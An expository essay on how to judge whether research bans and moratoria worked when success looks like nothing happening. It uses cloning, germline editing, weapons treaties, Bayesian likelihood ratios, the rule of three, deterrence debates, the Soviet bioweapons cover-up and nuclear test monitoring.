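# Judging whether research bans and moratoria worked when success means that nothing happened

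## What research restraint is, and what it means for it to have worked

Governments, scientific bodies and companies sometimes forbid or pause a line of research to prevent or delay a particular outcome. Most countries with rules on the subject forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. A 1995 treaty forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people. In 2026 some AI companies announced pauses. "Research restraint" means any rule, agreement, funding bar or shared norm that aims to stop or slow a line of research or its use. It is hard to judge whether a restraint worked, because if the unwanted outcome never happens, it might not have happened without the restraint either.

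Human reproductive cloning, which means making a child with the same genes as an existing person, is a good example. A scientist takes the nucleus out of an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of one of that person's body cells, and transfers the resulting embryo to a womb. When news broke in February 1997 that researchers had cloned a sheep, Dolly, this way, governments around the world hurried to ban human reproductive cloning. The technique has since improved. Researchers derived stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese group reported cloned monkeys in 2018. Yet nobody knows of a cloned child, and Lin, in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (September 2026), still reports no scientific evidence of one.

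Many countries never banned human reproductive cloning, and as far as the Stanford law professor Henry Greely could tell in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020), nobody had tried it in those countries either. He was most surprised that nobody had even announced a plan more recently, since several people had done so in the first years after Dolly. He called it "a real mystery" and invited readers to solve it. Whatever explains the absence of attempts in countries without bans might also have been enough to prevent them in countries with bans.

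### The forms restraint takes

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law of new technologies, defines restraint more narrowly in *Paths Untaken* (2022), as a decision to hold back indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. That excludes moratoria, which last only until a date or until someone meets a condition. Many restraints are temporary. *Variations and voids* surveys national cloning laws and lists both a permanent British ban on reproductive cloning from 2001 and a Russian law of 2002 that imposed only a moratorium. A single statute can also contain both kinds of restraint. *The Evolution of Legislation in the Field of Medically Assisted Reproduction* describes the Dutch Embryos Law of 2002, which banned reproductive cloning outright and put a five-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research.

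Treaties and declarations between states are often weaker than they sound. The Council of Europe's 1998 protocol on cloning forbids attempting to make a person with the same genes as someone else, alive or dead, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*. But only 23 of the Council's 47 member states had ratified it when Langlois (2017) wrote *The global governance of human cloning*. The United Nations spent four years negotiating a binding treaty, then gave up. Some states feared that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would endorse research cloning, and states that wanted research cloning would not accept a ban on both. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

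A funding bar leaves the work legal but denies it public money. Some US states treat cloning research this way, according to The New Atlantis' *State Laws on Human Cloning*. In a professional moratorium, scientists ask each other to hold off on the work. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a group of prominent researchers called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. A company can also decide not to build or release something, and can reverse that decision at any time.

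These forms of restraint affect different people. A funding bar has no effect on a rich private clinic. A call in *Nature* matters to scientists who care what their colleagues think, but it probably mattered very little to the UFO religion that had a cloning laboratory. So when we ask whether a restraint worked, we usually need to specify on whom.

### Restraint on research and restraint on use

Some restraints forbid research into how to do something, and others forbid only doing it. Japan's new law on gene-edited embryos is a restraint on use. It bans implanting such embryos in a human or animal womb, on penalty of up to ten years in prison, but leaves basic research legal, as Tuoi Tre News reports in *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Researchers must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

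Japan fits a wider pattern of restricting reproductive uses more than laboratory research. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) surveyed the policies of 106 countries and found that 75 prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Only 23 prohibit editing embryos purely for laboratory research, 11 explicitly permit it, and most have no specific policy on it. Some American states make the same distinction in their cloning laws. By The New Atlantis' count, ten ban cloning to produce children but permit it for biomedical research, while seven clearly ban it for any purpose.

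Whether a restraint applies to use or to research affects what we can conclude when the forbidden thing does not happen. If only use is restrained, research continues and the thing gets easier every year, so difficulty becomes a weaker explanation for why nobody has done it. If research is restrained, the thing may stay difficult because nobody is allowed to work on it. Difficulty is then no longer an alternative to the explanation that the ban worked, since the ban may have caused the difficulty.

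### Three cases

Of these cases, reproductive cloning has the most prohibitions and the most gaps. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, opposed it in a 1997 declaration, the Council of Europe followed in 1998, and dozens of countries have their own laws against it. The United States has no federal law against it, though several states do, as the Center for Genetics and Society notes in *Human Cloning*.

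Germline editing means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting person's descendants inherit the change. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine rules it out by allowing changes to the human genome only for medical purposes and only if the aim is not to alter descendants' genomes. None of the 106 countries in the 2020 survey permitted it for reproduction, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*.

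In October 1995, states adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons to the UN convention on inhumane weapons. It entered into force in July 1998 and has 109 parties by the count in vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. It forbids using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently. It does not forbid developing or stockpiling them, and it has no provision for checking compliance, as the Federation of American Scientists points out.

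### The target event and the counterfactual

To judge whether a restraint worked, one must first say what it was supposed to prevent, here called the target event. For cloning, the target event is the birth of a cloned child. It could instead have been the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, or the making of such an embryo in a dish. The choice changes the verdict, because scientists have made cloned embryos many times. The laser protocol has an especially narrow target event. The treaty text (United Nations, 1995) exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of other military uses of lasers, including lasers aimed at optical equipment. It also covers only irreversible loss of vision, worse than 20/200 in both eyes, so a soldier who loses the sight of one eye to a laser range-finder would not count.

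The counterfactual is what would have happened without the restraint, all else being equal. Nobody can observe it, and the obvious substitutes, such as forecasts from the time, are poor. *Human Cloning Policies* reports that early in the debate, estimates of when a cloned child would arrive if nobody acted ranged from immediately to five or ten years. The forecasters had misjudged the biology, as researchers did not get stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. The absence of a cloned child long after the forecast dates is therefore weak evidence that the bans caused a very long delay.

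"All else being equal" also requires a choice about what to hold equal. Suppose the public disgust that produced a cloning ban would have deterred most doctors anyway. If we imagine removing the law but not the disgust, the law's effect looks small. If we imagine removing both, the effect looks large, but it is the effect of a whole moral climate rather than of the law alone. Both comparisons are legitimate, and people who disagree about whether a ban worked are sometimes making different ones.

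Maas describes how, for centuries, people in England did not pursue mechanised sawmills because of a widespread but false belief that Parliament had outlawed them. A restraint acts through what people believe about it, and they may believe it is stronger or weaker than its text.

### Two measures of effect

Effectiveness is the difference a restraint made, compared with the counterfactual. There are two useful ways to put a number on it.

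One measure of a restraint's effect is how much it lowers the probability that the target event happens by a given date. If P₀(t) is the probability that the event happens by year t without the restraint, and P₁(t) is the probability with it, then the effect by year t is P₀(t) − P₁(t).

The other is the effective delay, or how much later the event arrives because of the restraint. The average delay is the expected arrival time with the restraint minus the expected arrival time without it.

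An invented example shows how they relate. Say that without a ban there is a 5% chance each year that someone does the forbidden thing for the first time, and that a ban cuts this to 1%. After ten years the probability is 40% without the ban and just under 10% with it, so the ban has lowered it by about 31 percentage points. After 50 years the gap is about 53 points. After 200 years it has shrunk to 13, because by then the event has probably happened either way. The average wait, meanwhile, goes from 20 years to 100, an effective delay of 80 years. (The two measures are tied together: add up the fall in probability over every year and the total is the average delay.)

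A claim that a ban "cut the risk by half" means little without a date. A restraint that only postpones something can accurately be called a success at year ten and a failure at year 200. The best measure depends on the aim. The probability that the thing happens over a long horizon matters most if the aim is to prevent it forever, while the length of the delay matters most if the aim is to buy time for safety work.

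The effective delay can also be shorter or longer than the restraint. A five-year moratorium delays nothing if the field would have spent those five years stuck on another problem. It can delay research by more than five years if laboratories close and their staff move to other work.

### Compliance, effectiveness and net benefit

Compliance is behaviour that matches the rule, whatever its cause. People who never wanted a cloned child comply with the ban on making one. Compliance is usually much easier to see than effectiveness, so people tend to use it as a substitute. In February 1998, six months before the protocol on blinding laser weapons came into force, the International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed it as showing the role of humanitarian law in "preventing a horrific new form of suffering", in a press release that *Blinding Laser Weapons Protocol* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998)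 reprints. The committee may have been right, but the lack of blinded soldiers at that date could not have shown that it was.

A further step is to judge net benefit, which is the value of what the restraint prevented minus all the harm it caused, including treatments nobody developed and work that moved somewhere worse. The four invented cases below show how much these three things can differ.

| Case | Compliance | Effectiveness | Net benefit |
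|---|---|---|---|
| A country bans cloned births. No clinic there could or would have tried. | Full | Zero | Slightly negative: the law cost something to write |
| Ten clinics would have implanted edited embryos. A ban deters nine and the tenth goes ahead. | Breached | Large | Positive, if the edits would have done more harm than good |
| A ban stops all ten clinics, but the technique was safe and would have prevented a fatal disease. | Full | Large | Negative |
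| A state cuts off public funding. Private clinics do the same work in the same year. | Full | Zero | Negative, if private clinics are less careful |

People most often get the second row wrong, because they notice a breach and who committed it but don't see the nine clinics that held back. One violation proves only that a rule falls short of perfect effectiveness, which is an easy standard to fail.

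The current dispute over germline editing belongs in the third row. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, wants to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Someone could fully accept that argument and still think the bans have been very effective, because the complaint that a ban leads to deaths only makes sense if the ban is working.

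### Other explanations for an absence

When the target event does not happen, the restraint is one candidate explanation. There are six others, and cloning offers some evidence for each.

- No demand: hardly anyone wanted to do it. Greely says there is "no good reason" to make human clones, in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?*, and suggests that the subject has gone out of fashion. His own 2020 essay gives reasons for doubt, though, since grieving parents and egocentric billionaires are still around.
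- Technical difficulty: people could not do it, or not at a tolerable cost. The Chinese group used about 80 cloned embryos to get two live monkeys.
- Concealment: someone did it and nobody found out. A cloned child would look like any other child. Clonaid, the company of the UFO religion, claimed 14 clones by 2004 and allowed no independent tests. Hardly anyone believes it, but a real clone whose parents kept quiet would leave even less of a trace.
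- Selection: governments find it easiest to ban things that were not going to happen much anyway, so a list of bans will be full of apparent successes. In 1997 they were banning a procedure that nobody had tried on humans.
- Displacement: the work moved to another place, funder or organisation. When the US Food and Drug Administration stopped Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, the group moved its operations to the Bahamas.
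- Substitution: people turned to something permitted that served much the same purpose. Many researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells matched to a patient. From 2007 they could make such cells from human skin, with no embryo at all.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some may themselves be effects of the restraint. If years of public condemnation are the reason that no ambitious doctor wants to be the first to clone a child, then the norm worked by reducing demand. If a ban on cloning embryos pushed laboratories towards skin cells, the ban should get credit for that switch. So anyone who finds that demand was low also has to ask whether it was low before the restraint began.

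Maas argues that people also underrate restraint, because they forget technologies that nobody built and easily assume afterwards that an abandoned project could never have worked. His list of abandoned projects includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Some of these seem to have been abandoned because of cost or infighting. In a few cases, he finds, decision-makers held back out of concern about risk, treaty commitments or their country's standing.

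## How much an absence can prove

The more surprising an absence would have been without a ban or moratorium, the stronger the evidence that the restriction worked. Suppose a country bans cloning and 20 years pass without a cloned child. That is strong evidence that the ban worked if clinics were about to start cloning when it came in, but almost none if no clinic could have done it.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the restraint was effective than if it was not. When the evidence is an absence:

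likelihood ratio = P(no event, if the restraint was effective) ÷ P(no event, if it was not)

A ratio of 1 means that the absence was equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's mind.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

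odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds of x to 1 back into a probability, divide x by x + 1.

If someone gives a ban an even chance of being effective, then learns something four times as probable if the ban is effective as if it isn't, their odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. The same evidence moves a sceptic who started at 10% from odds of 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31%. The two can agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the ban.

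Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the popular slogan to the contrary. Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, gives a short proof. Your confidence in a claim before you look has to be a weighted average of your confidence if you find something and your confidence if you find nothing. If one of those is above the average, the other must be below it. So if the birth of a cloned child would lower our confidence in a ban, every year without one has to raise it, at least slightly. Finding nothing is only weak evidence when there was little chance of finding anything. Fossils, for example, form so rarely that a missing one is very weak evidence that the animal never lived.

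### The same 20 years at different rates

Suppose that without a restraint the event would happen at a constant average rate of r per year. The chance that it hasn't happened yet then falls by the same factor each year, and after t years it is exp(−rt), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rt. Suppose also that an effective ban gives a 95% chance of no event in 20 years, while an ineffective one leaves the rate at r.

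| Rate without an effective ban | Chance of 20 quiet years anyway | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 a year (one event every 5 years on average) | 1.8% | about 52 | 98% |
| 0.05 a year (one every 20 years) | 37% | about 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.01 a year (one every 100 years) | 82% | about 1.16 | 54% |

The observation is the same in every row, but it is nearly conclusive at the top of the table and very weak evidence at the bottom. Waiting longer helps little when the rate is low. At a rate of 0.2 a year, it takes about 12 years without an event to reach a likelihood ratio of 10. At 0.01, it takes about 235 years, even on the generous assumption that an effective ban would still have a 95% chance of no event over that whole period.

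When the evidence that a ban worked is weak because events were already rare, the ban could not have lowered the risk by much either. If 0.2 events a year would be expected without a ban, an effective ban cuts the chance of an event within 20 years from 98% to 5%. At 0.01 events a year, it cuts the chance from 18% to 5%.

Real rates change over time, but the formula still works with the sum of the yearly rates in place of rt. If nobody could do the forbidden thing for the first 15 years and the rate then jumped to 0.2 for the last five, the sum is 1 rather than 4, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.6 rather than 52. The years before anyone could have done it add nothing to the sum. Cloning proved harder than early forecasters expected, so someone who counts quiet years from the first bans in the late 1990s is probably counting too many.

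### Trials too small to find anything

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a trial finds no difference between two treatments. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared octreotide with sclerotherapy for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers reported that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. This gave them only a 5% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the treatments differed enough to matter to patients. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

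By convention, a result is significant if it would turn up at most 5% of the time when the treatments do not differ. The trial therefore had about a 95% chance of finding no significant difference if the treatments did not differ, and it had about the same chance if they did. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so the result was almost no evidence either way. Similarly, 20 quiet years reveal little about whether a ban worked if the banned thing almost certainly wasn't going to happen, because those years were almost certain with or without the ban.

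Weak results can be convincing when combined, though. Altman and Bland also discuss 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five were statistically significant on their own, but together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%.

Countries are not independent, so we can't pool their quiet years in the same way. Take 20 countries with bans, each with a rate of 0.01 and 20 quiet years. If they were independent, multiplying their ratios of 1.16 together would give a respectable ratio of about 20. But if cloning a human was too hard for anyone anywhere, that one fact explains why nothing happened in all 20, and the twentieth country adds almost nothing to the first. The drug trials also had patients who did not get the drug. The nearest equivalent for cloning is the countries without bans, which seem to have been just as quiet.

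### The rule of three

If something has not happened in n independent opportunities, the 95% upper bound on its probability per opportunity is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this statistical shortcut, for any n above 30, to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

If each of n independent trials has probability p of producing an event, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a chance below 5% counts as implausible, the highest plausible p is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When events occur at a constant yearly rate, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 3/t on that rate after t years without an event. By this standard, twenty quiet years under a ban put the rate under the ban at no more than about 0.15 events a year.

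That bound applies only to the rate with the ban in place. Effectiveness is the difference between that rate and the rate without a ban, which the bound doesn't cover. In the bottom row of the table above, the rate without a ban is 0.01, which is 15 times lower than the bound. The 20 quiet years alone therefore can't rule out that the ban raised the rate.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example from radiology. A contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. The first 167 patients given a new agent have no reactions. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at up to 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's. The old agent would itself have produced no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to bring the bound down to the old agent's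 risk. The radiologists at least know that risk from years of use. Judging a ban requires a similar comparison with what would have happened without it, and often nobody has any data on that.

It is also hard to decide what n should count. For a cloning ban, it could be years, clinics, patients or embryos. Suppose a country has 500 fertility clinics and 20 years pass without an event. Counting years gives an upper bound of 0.15 events a year. Counting clinic-years gives an n of 10,000 and a bound of 0.03% per clinic-year, which sounds far more reassuring. Across 500 clinics, though, that is still 0.15 events a year. However finely we divide the period, the bound amounts to about three expected events in total, so increasing n this way adds no evidence.

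The bound also depends on which clinics are counted. If only five of the 500 could have cloned anyone, there were 100 clinic-years of real opportunity, and the bound for those five clinics is 3% per clinic-year. Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, describe the same problem in research on war. Suppose a study finds that having the same superpower as an ally reduces the probability of war between two states by 10%, but half of the pairs in the sample never had any hostile intentions. The effect must then be 20% in the other half. Including irrelevant cases therefore makes both the danger and the effect of the restraint look smaller.

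A Bayesian estimate that starts from a neutral assumption about the risk doesn't work well either when the count is zero. Winkler and colleagues show that statisticians use several "neutral" assumptions, which then give very different answers. With no events in 20 trials, the upper limit can be anywhere from almost nothing to 13%. They recommend using whatever real information exists. For the contrast agent, they started from a best guess equal to the old agent's risk, and the upper limit came out at 0.11% instead of 1.8%. For a ban, the real information would be about how hard the forbidden research was and who wanted to do it.

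*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns against treating the upper bound as the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-alarm rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. Using the paper's best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. The bound was therefore not the cautious choice, because it made the illness look less likely. The same problem can arise with bans. An analyst who assumes a high event rate without the ban, to avoid underestimating the danger, will also get a likelihood ratio that makes the ban look more effective. The paper adds that decision-makers who use the rule to compare two options may end up comparing a pessimistic bound for one with an ordinary estimate for the other.

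### Two arguments with a missing premise

Defenders of a ban often argue that it works because the forbidden thing has not happened. Written out in full for cloning, the argument is:

1. A ban forbids cloning a child.
2. Nobody has cloned a child since (assuming that we would have heard about it).
3. *Missing:* without the ban, all else being equal, somebody probably would have.
4. So the ban probably prevented it.

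The argument is good with premise 3 included, but that premise is nearly the whole conclusion. Anyone who asserts it is claiming that the technique worked well enough, that somebody wanted to use it, and that nothing but the ban would have stopped them. In the worked example, this means claiming that r is high.

Critics have a mirror image of this argument:

1. Since the ban, nobody has tried to clone a child or shown much interest in doing so.
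2. *Missing:* people would have been just as uninterested without the ban.
3. So nobody would have done it anyway.
4. So the ban did nothing.

The evidence of low interest comes from under the ban, which may itself have lowered interest. Evidence from before the ban, or from places it didn't cover, would be better.

Both arguments feel convincing because silence really does support both conclusions. Start with three possibilities, each with a probability of one third, and then observe 20 quiet years:

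| Possibility | Chance of 20 quiet years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rate (0.2), and the ban is effective | 95% | 33% | 53% |
| High rate (0.2), and the ban does nothing | 1.8% | 33% | 1% |
| Low rate (0.01), and the ban does nothing | 82% | 33% | 46% |

The quiet years almost rule out the possibility that many people were about to do the banned research and the ban failed to stop them. The probability of the defenders' view rises from 33% to 53% and that of the critics' view from 33% to 46%, so both can accurately report that the evidence supports them. But the likelihood ratio between the two views is only 1.16, so more quiet years will separate them very slowly. Evidence about r, such as how often the technique fails or whether anyone had plans, could separate them much faster.

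Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, questions whether probabilities explain how scientists use absences. Researchers who study the distant past often cite missing evidence even though they had little chance of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because the absence gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. That seems like a good reason to start an investigation, but it does not make the absence stronger evidence. Similarly, Greely's puzzle about the countries without cloning bans proves little about bans by itself, but it helps researchers decide which facts to look for.

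### The same problem in the study of deterrence

Political scientists argued at length about a very similar question in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A state deters an attack by convincing a possible attacker that the costs would exceed the gains. If deterrence succeeds, no attack comes, and researchers have to judge whether one would have come without it. *Deterrence* (Lebow and Stein, 1990) warns that successes are hard to identify, as are the intentions of would-be attackers.

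Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the target, and they counted 34 in which deterrence succeeded. Lebow and Stein accepted only ten of these cases as real attempts at deterrence and found at most two successes. Fearon (2002) points out in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that both sides used the same definition of success. They disagreed about the evidence needed to show that a state meant to attack. Huth and Russett accepted public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein thought that states move troops for too many reasons, and wanted documents and other historical evidence. They rejected most of the cases because they could not establish that the attacker seriously intended to attack or the defender to defend.

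Lebow and Stein note that President Soekarno of Indonesia threatened to take West Irian, the western half of New Guinea, by force. But the chief of the general staff warned that the army could not invade before the middle of 1962, and a political settlement came before the generals thought they were ready. Anyone who credits deterrence with preventing the invasion has to explain why Indonesia would have invaded sooner without a threat from the other side. It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union intended to attack Turkey in 1946. Two of the histories that Lebow and Stein cite mention no impending attack and treat Soviet pressure on Turkey as purely diplomatic. If they are right, there was no attack to deter. Studies also disagree about how to classify the same case. Achen and Snidal note that one study counts the 1958 crisis over the island of Quemoy as a success, another counts it as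 a failure, and a third leaves it out.

Even a documented intention to attack does not prove that deterrence worked, because the attacker might have called off the attack for some other reason. Lebow and Stein recognised the question of what would have happened if the defender had made less effort, but left it outside the scope of their analysis.

Studies of crises also miss the cases where deterrence worked so well that nobody made a threat, because a crisis begins only after a state has issued a challenge. Achen and Snidal considered tests that relied on case studies of crises "so biased as to be useless". Fearon adds that a state that issues a challenge despite expecting resistance is probably very determined, so even credible threats will often fail within crises. Studies of research bans plausibly have the same problem, because the people who openly test a ban are the ones it was least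 likely to stop.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that without experiments there are only two ways to support a claim about what would have happened: compare real cases that differ in the supposed cause, or imagine the same case without it and argue about what would have followed. Comparison can fail, as it does for the absence of war between major powers since 1945. Many people credit nuclear weapons, but the political scientist John Mueller thought that the memory of the Second World War, the superpowers' contentment with the postwar order, Soviet ideology and the fear of escalation would have been enough to prevent war. No earlier period can separate these explanations, because before 1945 nuclear weapons did not exist and the social changes that Mueller emphasised had not gone far. That leaves argument about an imagined world, which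 has to draw on general principles and historical facts. Mueller's principle was that states start wars only when they expect to profit from them.

If every country banned cloning, researchers would be in Mueller's position, with nothing to compare the outcome with. Because only some countries ban it, researchers can make some comparisons, although countries with and without bans differ in many other ways.

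Fearon requires imagined cases to meet a condition he calls "cotenability", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. The change we imagine has to be compatible with everything else we hold fixed. If removing the cause would also have changed other things that affect the outcome, we have to take account of those changes. A case can meet this condition even if the cause was bound to occur. Fearon expects the condition to be easier to meet for a small cause, such as a specific policy decision, than for a large one such as nationalism, partly because records often show that leaders considered several options. By that standard, it is fairly easy to imagine Britain without its 2001 ban on reproductive cloning, since a bill can fail for reasons that have little to do with cloning. A Britain where nobody objected to cloning and everything else was the same is much harder to imagine.

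## Absent or only unseen

The calculations so far assume that 20 years without a known event were 20 years without an event. But people can do forbidden things in secret, so we know only that no event was reported. How strongly the lack of reports suggests that no event occurred depends on the detection probability, d, which is the chance that a target event would have become known if it had occurred.

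If each event has the same independent chance d of coming to light, the yearly rate r in the earlier formula becomes r × d, and the chance of hearing nothing for t years is:

P(no report) = exp(−rdt)

If a ban does nothing and events occur at the high rate from before, 0.2 a year, about four will happen over 20 years. The table shows how likely it is that nobody hears of any of them.

| Detection probability | Chance of 20 silent years if the ban does nothing | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
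|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | about 52 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 14% | about 7 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 67% | about 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 96% | about 1.04 | 51% |

(The chance of silence under an effective ban rises slightly too, from 95% to 99.5% when d is 0.1, because the rare breach would also tend to stay hidden.)

The rule of three changes in the same way, and the upper bound on the yearly rate becomes 3/(dt). If each event has a 0.1 chance of being detected (d = 0.1), twenty years with no detected events are compatible with as many as 1.5 events a year, or 30 in total.

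The assumption of independence often makes silence look like stronger evidence of compliance than it is, because a government that can hide one laboratory can probably hide the next. If there is a 20% chance that a violator can hide everything indefinitely, then the probability of silence given a violation is at least 20% however long the silence lasts, and the likelihood ratio can never exceed 5.

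### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told the US Congress that American and Soviet negotiators had deleted a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the original British draft. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own weapons programme.

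The expanded programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. Part of it operated under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for wartime and together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the whole programme began in the 1920s and involved 65,000 people.

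In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents. In October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident. The CIA considered the rumours that month and found too little evidence to blame an illegal weapon. When more detailed reports appeared in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks, so they had held some of the evidence for months without recognising it.

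In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee concluded in its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the plant was still producing them.

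Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some serious scientists found this believable. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime advocate of banning biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he was sceptical of the American explanation. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He could not take a team to the city until 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military plant, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

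In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments kept this quiet and protested privately in May 1990. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that officials decided to continue the concealment. That August, the Soviet foreign minister's talking points still included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation to President Bush in February 1992 and to the public that spring.

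How long an observer would have wrongly judged the treaty a success depends on what they could see and how much proof they wanted.

| Observer | What would have changed the verdict | Time since March 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence analyst who accepted circumstantial evidence | The March 1980 assessment | 5 years |
| A British or American official who wanted an inside witness | Pasechnik's defection, October 1989 | 14½ years |
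| A member of the public who wanted an admission | Yeltsin's statements, spring 1992 | 17 years |
| A scientist who wanted published physical evidence about Sverdlovsk | Meselson's paper, November 1994 | Almost 20 years |

For a careful outsider, 17 years seems the fairest figure. The five-year figure owes a lot to luck, since there would have been no outbreak to investigate without the missing filter. American agencies had older suspicions. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* stated publicly that the United States had monitored the Soviet programme for decades. But these suspicions did not amount to detection, and Pasechnik's account showed how much the agencies had missed.

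The observer would also have been wrong about the direction of change, because the Soviet programme grew while the treaty appeared to be working. The treaty may still have affected other countries, but silence from the Soviet Union was very weak evidence that it was complying. It is also unclear when the programme ended. Leitenberg notes that Britain and the United States believed it was still running in September 1992, and that three military laboratories remained closed to outsiders when he testified in 2014.

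### Nuclear tests, where silence has a known value

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network already operates. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), has certified 307 of a planned 337 facilities. They monitor the ground, oceans and air for waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

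The organisation puts the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A threshold of this kind describes d. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) defines it as the size at which there is a 90% chance that enough stations will pick up an explosion to locate it. Counting only the main seismic stations running in 2007, the council's experts put that size at 220 to 560 tonnes worldwide, depending on the rock, and at 90 to 220 tonnes in Asia, Europe and North Africa. These figures apply only if the tester does not try to muffle the explosion.

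The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. In 2006, when the network was only about 60% complete, 22 seismic stations and a radionuclide station in Canada detected the first test, according to the Arms Control Association. The CTBTO counted 94 seismic and two infrasound stations that detected the 2013 test, and its radionuclide stations picked up matching radioactivity some weeks later. This record is more informative because North Korea announced the tests, which gives a count that does not depend on the network. Still, six tests are a small sample. A network with a detection probability d of only 61% would detect all six about 5% of the time.

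Earthquakes provide a much larger sample. They become about ten times more common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so seismologists can estimate how many small ones a network should have recorded and compare that with the actual count. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) applies this method to more than 5,000 recorded events in the region around Lop Nor, China's former test site. It finds that the official catalogue is roughly complete down to magnitude 4.0 and misses a growing share of events below that. There is no comparable record of harmless events for measuring how often intelligence agencies miss a secret laboratory.

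If d is 0.9, twenty silent years at our high rate give a likelihood ratio of about 35, not far below the 52 for perfect detection. So the network's silence is good evidence that nobody has set off an ordinary one-kiloton explosion. But it can't show that the treaty is the reason, since countries may have had little interest in testing anyway.

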